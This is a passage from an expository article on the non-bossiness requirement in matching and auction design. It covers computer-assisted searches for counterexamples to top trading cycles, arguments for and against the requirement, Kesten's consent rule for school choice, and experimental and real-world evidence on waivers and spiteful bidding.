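| 2 and 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 and 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 and 1 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 and 2 | 32 | 288 | 864 |

In the last case, some more rules appear when agents can rank other houses of the same type above their own. All 248,832 tie-breaking structures produce only 336 different rules, so 528 of the 864 rules do not come from top trading cycles.

The search does not impose house-by-house non-bossiness or consistency. Neither is needed in the smaller markets, where every rule that meets the three weaker requirements is already equivalent to top trading cycles. In the five-agent market, we cannot tell from the figure of 864 how many rules meet all five requirements, but Klaus proves by hand that the rule above meets them.

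When the set of agents is fixed, five agents are therefore the minimum with two types, and they must be divided three and two. Four are enough if a rule must also cover smaller groups with the same tie-breaking, as Klaus shows with a counterexample that has two owners of each type. With all four agents present, her rule is equivalent to a top trading cycles rule in which agent 3 ranks agent 2's house above agent 1's, but when agent 4 is absent, equivalence requires the opposite order.

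### Errors in the program

Endriss (2020), in *Analysis of One-to-One Matching Mechanisms via SAT Solving*, raises two objections to this kind of evidence, that the script may produce the wrong constraints and that the solver may have a bug. He thinks the second is unlikely to matter much and notes that people can proofread a script as they would a paper. If the constraints have no solution, software can also extract a small contradictory subset, which may be short enough to turn into an ordinary proof.

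A computer proof can be wrong. Brandt and his co-authors reported a computer proof that, with up to five agents and as many houses, random serial dictatorship is the only rule that is strategy-proof, treats agents with the same preferences equally, and always produces efficient assignments. They later withdrew the claim because they doubted that the program was correct. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) report in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* that Basteck and Ehlers have since constructed other rules with these properties for all markets with at least five agents and five objects, so the claim is false for five agents, although it is true for four.

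Klaus wrote the solver script with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and checked the results with a separate script written with help from OpenAI's ChatGPT. The second script uses exhaustive enumeration and backtracking instead of a solver, so a solver bug could not affect both. Klaus also used both models to check the proofs and examples after writing them, and published both scripts with the paper.

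The proof of the five-agent counterexample is short enough to check by hand, without either script. The claim that no smaller counterexample exists relies on both scripts, because it assumes that the search missed no rule.

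## Reasons for the requirement, objections, and how people behave

A proof or a program can show whether a rule is non-bossy, but not whether it should be. Thomson observes that most authors who impose the requirement treat its appeal as self-evident. The name may add to that appeal, but it is not a sufficient reason for the requirement, because a dictatorship is typically non-bossy, and an agent who changes what others receive under a bossy rule does so without changing what she receives herself.

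### Simplicity of design

Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein argued for non-bossiness using divisible goods. Many ways of dividing such goods, including competitive markets, determine the outcome by two kinds of condition. The shares must add up to the supply, and each person's marginal rate of substitution (how much of one good she would give up for a little more of another) must match a common price. If preferences change but these rates stay the same at everyone's current share, the conditions still hold and the outcome doesn't change. Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein argued that a bossy rule cannot have this simple form.

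Thomson replies that a competitive market can itself be bossy. In his example, three agents each own five units of each of two goods, which at first trade one for one. Agent 1 does not trade, while agent 2 gives agent 3 two units of good 2 for two units of good 1. If agent 1 values good 2 more highly, its price doubles. She still keeps her five units of each good, but agent 2 now receives four units of good 1 for the same two units of good 2. The example depends on agents 2 and 3 having kinked preferences, so that they trade the same amount of good 2 at either price.

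Some non-bossy rules also lack the simple form. Indivisible seats have no marginal rates, so the argument gives no reason to impose non-bossiness on school choice.

### Protection against collusion

The most common argument for non-bossiness is that a bossy rule encourages agents to do each other favours. In the first section's example with two seats at a, agent 1 can get agent 3 the other seat by swapping b and c in her report. Because the rule is strategy-proof, agent 3 can report honestly, so neither of them takes a risk. Nobody can prove that agent 1's ranking is false, and since she loses nothing by lying, even a tiny bribe is enough to make it worthwhile.

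Thomson argues that non-bossiness is too weak to prevent bribery, because it ignores lies that leave the liar with a worse assignment, for which another agent can compensate her. Suppose a and b have one seat each and agent 1 chooses before agent 2. Agent 1 values a at 10 and b at 9, and agent 2 values a at 10 and b at 1. If agent 2 pays her 2 to take b, agent 1 ends up with 11 instead of 10, and agent 2 with 8 instead of 1. This serial dictatorship is non-bossy, but it violates Schummer's stronger requirement of bribe-proofness, which excludes such deals.

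Mizukami and Wakayama (2007), in *The Relation between Non-Bossiness and Monotonicity*, object that non-bossiness may be too strong a requirement. Together with strategy-proofness, it often implies group strategy-proofness, which protects even against plans to lie together that the members would abandon. A rule doesn't need that protection if people cannot sign binding agreements.

This second objection is weaker for seats with strict rankings. By the equivalence proof, if a strategy-proof rule is not group strategy-proof, then at some profile one agent can lie without losing anything and help another who reports honestly. Neither would gain by backing out. Thomson's objection applies to seats wherever money can change hands. Non-bossiness then raises the smallest workable bribe from almost nothing to the value of what the liar gives up, which may still be little.

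#### Reaching the outcome through a game

Mizukami and Wakayama also defend non-bossiness for a reason unrelated to collusion. On a broad class of preference domains, including strict rankings of objects, a bossy rule is never Nash implementable. A rule is Nash implementable if some game has an equilibrium at every profile of true preferences and every equilibrium gives the outcome the rule prescribes. The designer can then get the right outcome without relying on honest reports.

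To see why, suppose agent i gets x under both Rᵢ and R′ᵢ, but the two outcomes differ for others. Let Tᵢ rank x first. An equilibrium for either Rᵢ or R′ᵢ is also an equilibrium for Tᵢ, because agent i gets her favourite and nobody else's preferences have changed. So when her true ranking is Tᵢ, the game has two equilibria with different outcomes, but the rule can prescribe only one.

So no game can implement student-proposing deferred acceptance in this sense if the priorities contain a cycle. A non-bossy rule may also fail to be implementable, since implementation requires Maskin monotonicity. Thomson knows of no weaker kind of implementation that non-bossiness alone guarantees.

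### Solidarity

If one agent's preferences change and the others aren't responsible, it seems fair that none of the others should gain while another loses. When the rule is efficient and preferences are strict, this principle implies non-bossiness. Suppose an agent's report changes but she keeps her object. If the others all do at least as well as before and one does better, the old outcome was inefficient. If they all do no better and one does worse, the new outcome is inefficient. So the others must be exactly as well off as before, which under strict preferences means they keep their objects too.

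The converse fails, even for a serial dictatorship. Suppose a, b and c have one seat each and the agents choose in the order 1, 2, 3. Agent 2 ranks them a, c, b and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. If agent 1 takes a, agent 2 gets c and agent 3 gets b. If agent 1 takes b instead, agent 2 gains by getting a and agent 3 loses by getting c.

Non-bossiness applies only when a single agent's preferences change and her own assignment does not. Thomson sees no reason why someone who cares about solidarity should limit solidarity to this case.

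### Auditability

Suppose a school authority announces an assignment, and a parent suspects that it is not the one the rule prescribes. An auditor could check by reading everyone's full ranking, but families may want to keep their rankings private. Pycia and Ünver call a rule auditable if an auditor can check the announced assignment by comparing it with one alternative assignment and asking each agent which of the two they prefer.

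Formally, let f(R) = μ and let ν be any other assignment. If every agent compares μ and ν in the same way at R′ as at R, then f(R′) ≠ ν. So if the authority announces ν when the correct outcome is μ, the agents' comparisons of the two are enough to detect the error.

Under a serial dictatorship, the auditor looks for the first agent in the order whose assignment differs between μ and ν. If she prefers her object in μ, then ν is wrong, because that seat was available when she chose. The bossy rule with two seats at a cannot be checked this way. Its two outcomes in the first section's table differ only in which of agents 2 and 3 gets a and which gets b. Whichever outcome is correct, agent 1 is indifferent between them and agents 2 and 3 disagree, so the auditor would have to ask agent 1 how she ranks b and c.

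Every auditable rule is non-bossy. If an agent changes her report and keeps her object, everyone compares the old and new outcomes as before, so auditability does not allow the outcome to change. Some non-bossy rules, such as plurality voting, are not auditable. In the earlier example, voter 2 changes the winner from a₁ to a₃, although no voter has changed how she ranks a₁ against a₃.

Strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together imply auditability. Suppose f(R) = μ and f(R′) = ν are different allocations, but each agent compares them the same way at both profiles. In a new profile, let each agent rank her objects from μ and ν at the top, in the order she prefers them, and the rest below in alphabetical order. By Maskin monotonicity, the outcome at this profile must be μ because f(R) = μ, and must also be ν because f(R′) = ν, which is a contradiction.

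An auditable rule can still be manipulable. For example, with two agents and two objects, a rule could give agent 1 the object she ranks lower. This rule is auditable because comparing the two possible assignments reveals both agents' complete rankings, but agent 1 gains by reversing her report.

Auditability is therefore a good reason to want non-bossiness in a strategy-proof rule, because the two properties are equivalent for such rules. For other rules, someone who wants auditability has to require it directly. The definition also doesn't tell the auditor how to find the right challenger.

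### Agents with secondary goals

A broker who bids for two clients must get each of them the best possible result. But if two bids for client A lead to the same result for A, the broker can choose the one that helps client B. In *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023) study agents who behave like this, caring about others only when the choice doesn't affect their own outcome. The designer doesn't know whether an agent wants to help or harm, or whom.

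Thomson objects that agents in the standard model don't care what others receive and so have no motive to use their influence. Paes Leme and colleagues answer this objection by adding the motive to the model. They show that a rule is safe from manipulation by agents with this motive exactly when it is strategy-proof in the usual sense and non-bossy.

These rules involve payments, so non-bossiness covers what others pay as well as what they receive. For a single item, the only safe rules in which nobody loses by taking part are sequential posted prices, where the seller makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to the buyers in turn. No such rule always gives the item to the buyer who values it most, and none maximizes revenue. If all agents share one outcome, such as the location of a hospital, a safe rule must either be dictatorial or choose between only two outcomes.

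Several identical items are like an object with several seats if each buyer wants only one item. More rules are safe in this case. For example, the seller can offer each buyer a personal price and sell only if they all accept.

For school seats without payments, the strength of the argument for non-bossiness depends on whom students care about. Duque-Rosas and colleagues showed that deferred acceptance, though bossy, remains strategy-proof if students' secondary concern is who their schoolmates are. Full non-bossiness matters if they also care about who attends other schools, for example because a friend has applied there.

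Non-bossiness also does not protect against people who would accept a loss to help or harm someone. Bartling and Netzer (2014), in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, propose an auction with spiteful bidders in mind. At equilibrium, though not necessarily elsewhere, a bidder who deviates cannot change the other bidders' payoffs, even if she lowers her own payoff.

### What the requirement excludes

Thomson's general objection is that non-bossiness demands either too little or too much. If a rule satisfies a stronger property with a clear meaning, such as group strategy-proofness or solidarity, a theorem should use that property instead. If no suitable rule satisfies the stronger property, imposing non-bossiness may exclude good rules with little benefit.

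One such rule is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. It is strategy-proof, and with honest bids the item goes to whoever values it most. But the second-highest bidder can change the winner's price without affecting her own outcome, so the auction is bossy. The same happens with several seats. Suppose two identical seats are for sale and four buyers, each wanting one, bid 100, 90, 70 and 50. Both winners pay the highest losing bid, 70. If the third buyer bids 60 instead, both winners pay 60, and she still gets nothing and pays nothing.

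Thomson doesn't think that a rule should prevent a change in one agent's preferences from affecting what others receive when her own share stays the same. Her preferences help determine how scarce a good is, and a change in scarcity may justify changing others' shares.

Some authors weaken non-bossiness so that the Vickrey auction satisfies it. They require only that an agent who keeps her item or seat cannot change who gets the others, and they let payments vary. Paes Leme and colleagues object that it is unclear what kind of manipulation this weaker condition prevents. Public schools do not usually sell seats, so they lose nothing if non-bossiness rules out the Vickrey auction.

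Excluding deferred acceptance is a more serious drawback for school systems, because no other rule is both stable and strategy-proof. In other problems, non-bossiness can exclude every suitable rule. For example, when agents each own one object and may be indifferent between objects, some rules are efficient and strategy-proof and leave no owner worse off than with her own object, but all of these rules are bossy.

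Thomson concedes that non-bossiness has two merits. First, many other properties imply it, so a rule that violates it violates them too. For instance, Kojima's theorem that no stable rule is non-bossy in two-sided markets also implies that no stable rule there is group strategy-proof or consistent. Second, non-bossiness is technically useful because it limits how each assignment can depend on the whole profile, which often makes a characterization possible. Thomson hopes that later proofs will not need this assumption.

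The objection that non-bossiness requires too little is much weaker for strategy-proof rules with strict rankings, because such a rule is non-bossy exactly when it is group strategy-proof. The objection that it requires too much is harder to answer, and the loss of fairness described earlier strengthens it when agents receive several objects.

### Who influences whom, and in which direction

In *Influence in Private-Goods Allocation*, Raghavan (2018) distinguishes between bossy rules instead of banning them all. An agent has influence if she can change another agent's welfare without changing her own. Raghavan proposes two conditions on who may have influence, acyclicity and preservation, and two on its effect on welfare, positivity and oppositeness.

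Under mild restrictions, these conditions determine which other properties a strategy-proof rule has. Weak group strategy-proofness, which means that no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members, requires acyclicity and either positivity or preservation. Pareto efficiency requires acyclicity and oppositeness. The Vickrey auction and the doctor-optimal stable rule, a relative of student-proposing deferred acceptance, are acyclic and positive.

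Two earlier examples show why the direction matters. When agent 1 sets the order in which the others choose, swapping b and c in her report helps agent 3 and harms agent 2. Under an efficient rule, if an agent changes her report but keeps her object, any change that helps one agent must harm another. But in the four-student example of deferred acceptance, student j can help both i and k without harming anyone by withdrawing her hopeless application to a. A designer might want to encourage this second kind of influence because it lets an agent remove an inefficiency, whereas the first kind allows favouritism.

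### Kesten's consent rule

Kesten's efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance uses this second kind of influence. Students say in advance whether they consent to waive any priority that turns out not to help them. The rule first runs deferred acceptance and looks for interrupters. An interrupter is a student whom a school holds while it rejects someone else, and later rejects as well. If she has consented, the rule removes that school from her list and runs deferred acceptance again.

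In the four-student example, j is an interrupter at a because she holds a seat there when the school rejects k, and she later loses that seat to i. If she has consented, the rule removes a from her list, which has the same effect as withdrawing her application.

If there are several interrupters, the rule starts with the last one to be rejected. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) uses an example of Kesten's to explain the procedure and show why this order matters. Schools a, b and c have one seat each. School a ranks the students 3, 1, 2, and school b ranks them 1, 2, 3. Students 1 and 2 both rank the schools a, b, c, and student 3 ranks them b, a, c.

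Under deferred acceptance, student 1 gets b, student 2 gets c and student 3 gets a. Student 1 is an interrupter at a, and student 2 is a later interrupter at b. If the rule removes b from student 2's list, students 1 and 3 both get their first choices and student 2 still gets c. If it instead removed a from student 1's list, student 1 would displace student 3 at b, student 3 would displace student 2 at a, and the final assignment would not change.

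A student's consent to waive her priority never changes her own assignment but can improve other students' assignments. The rule is therefore bossy by design if we count the consent decision as part of her report. Under a non-bossy rule, a waiver that left her own assignment unchanged could not help anyone.

A drawback of the consent rule is that it is not strategy-proof, since some students can gain by misreporting their rankings. The rule also depends on people using their influence kindly when they have nothing to gain, and whether they do is a question for experiments.

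### Losing bidders who can raise the price

Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, tested whether people harm others when it costs them nothing. Each of 48 students at Maastricht University took part in 16 auctions with changing opponents. Bidders submitted an initial bid, learned the highest initial bid, and then had to submit a final bid at least as high as their own initial one. The highest final bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid. Losers could then buy an identical item at a fixed price.

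A bidder who didn't want to win could repeat her initial bid or raise it. If the highest initial bid was 100, she could safely bid 99 and make the winner pay at least 99. The winner could not tell whether spite or ordinary competition had raised the price, which ruled out retaliation as a motive.

Of the 768 final bids, 383 were below the highest initial bid and so gave the bidder a chance to be spiteful. In nearly 70% of these cases, the bidder either left the price unchanged or raised it as far as they safely could. Of the 45 students who had at least one chance, five always raised the price by the largest safe amount and six never raised it. By the authors' test, 73.3% behaved consistently over time, and most of the others became more spiteful.

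Bidders might have made some of the increases for other reasons, such as wanting to bid their true value after starting too low. Kimbrough and Reiss compared the final bids with the bidders' values and with the fixed price, but neither the values nor the price seemed to explain the pattern.

The experiment shows that a designer can't assume that people without a stake will leave others alone. But it could not measure kindness, because nobody could lower a bid. Losing bidders also knew how far they could safely raise their bids, whereas students in a school system rarely know whom a change in their rankings would affect. Because each auction sold one item for money, the results don't directly estimate how people would behave when several students share a school.

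### Students who can waive a priority

Cerrone and colleagues tested the consent rule in online experiments. In the main one, 500 participants played students in groups of five, with five schools that had one seat each. They repeated the task for 20 periods, and the groups changed every time. A participant earned 25 points for her first choice and 3 for her last, with each point worth €0.25. Everyone knew all the preferences and priorities.

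Some participants used ordinary deferred acceptance. The others used one of three versions of the consent rule, in which they could opt in to the waiver, could opt out of it, or had no choice. Participants with a choice made it before they knew whether they would be interrupters. The instructions said that a waiver would never affect their own assignment but might improve someone else's.

| Rule | Consented | Efficient assignments | Truthful rankings |
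|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | no waiver | 6.04% | 43.88% |
| Consent, opt-in | 52.00% | 43.93% | 70.93% |
| Consent, opt-out | 55.29% | 54.79% | 68.17% |
| Waiver enforced | no choice | 80.42% | 62.20% |

Participants agreed to a waiver that did them no harm in about half the decisions, and making consent the default had no robust effect. In the opt-in version, the consent rate started very high and fell steeply over the first nine periods.

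Participants who were asked why they refused consent said they had forgotten to tick the box, wanted to test whether their own assignment really stayed the same, or were responding to what they saw as others' reluctance to consent. Cerrone and colleagues think distrust of the mechanism is a more plausible explanation for refusal than spite.

More participants reported truthfully under the consent rule than under deferred acceptance, although only deferred acceptance is strategy-proof. In the main experiment, truthful reporting was an equilibrium under both rules. A further 470 participants were given two sets of preferences and priorities under which some students could gain by misreporting under the consent rule. Truthful reporting was still more common under the consent rule, at 70.29% against 54.65% with one set and 64.36% against 55.04% with the other.

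The gain in efficiency partly reflects the design. Cerrone and colleagues chose preferences and priorities that produce three interrupters under honest reports, so the 6.04% cannot be used to estimate how deferred acceptance performs elsewhere. Schools with more seats may have fewer interrupters, as in the four-student example when school a has a third seat.

The experiment also offered influence as a separate, clearly labelled choice, so it does not show whether students would notice that their rankings could help or harm others, or whether they would act on it. Since it had no treatment with a non-bossy rule such as top trading cycles, it can't show how non-bossiness itself affects behaviour.

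### Evidence from school admissions

Cerrone and colleagues cite a study of New York City's 2006–7 high school match, which found that about 4,300 eighth graders could have attended a school they preferred without harm to any other student. The inefficiency of deferred acceptance can therefore be large in a real system with many seats per school. The figure does not measure how many students could have prevented the loss by changing their own reports, and ties in priorities also contribute to such losses.

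School authorities have not treated non-bossiness as decisive. Boston considered top trading cycles, which is non-bossy, but chose deferred acceptance because of concerns about how top trading cycles treats priorities. New Orleans adopted top trading cycles and replaced it with deferred acceptance a year later.

In 2015 an Amsterdam court ruled that students could not swap school seats after the assignment, because a student with a poor lottery number could then get ahead of someone with a better one. The court also feared that students would apply to popular schools just to have something to trade. Kesten's rule avoids the first problem by requiring consent from the students whose priorities are at stake.

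The Flemish Ministry of Education in Belgium has taken first steps to adopt Kesten's rule. A 2019 decree appeared to demand both efficiency and respect for priorities, which no rule can always guarantee without waivers. When Cerrone and colleagues wrote, the ministry still needed a legal reform before it could begin. Consent rates from that system would show whether families with real school places at stake are as willing to waive their priorities as the participants in the experiment were.
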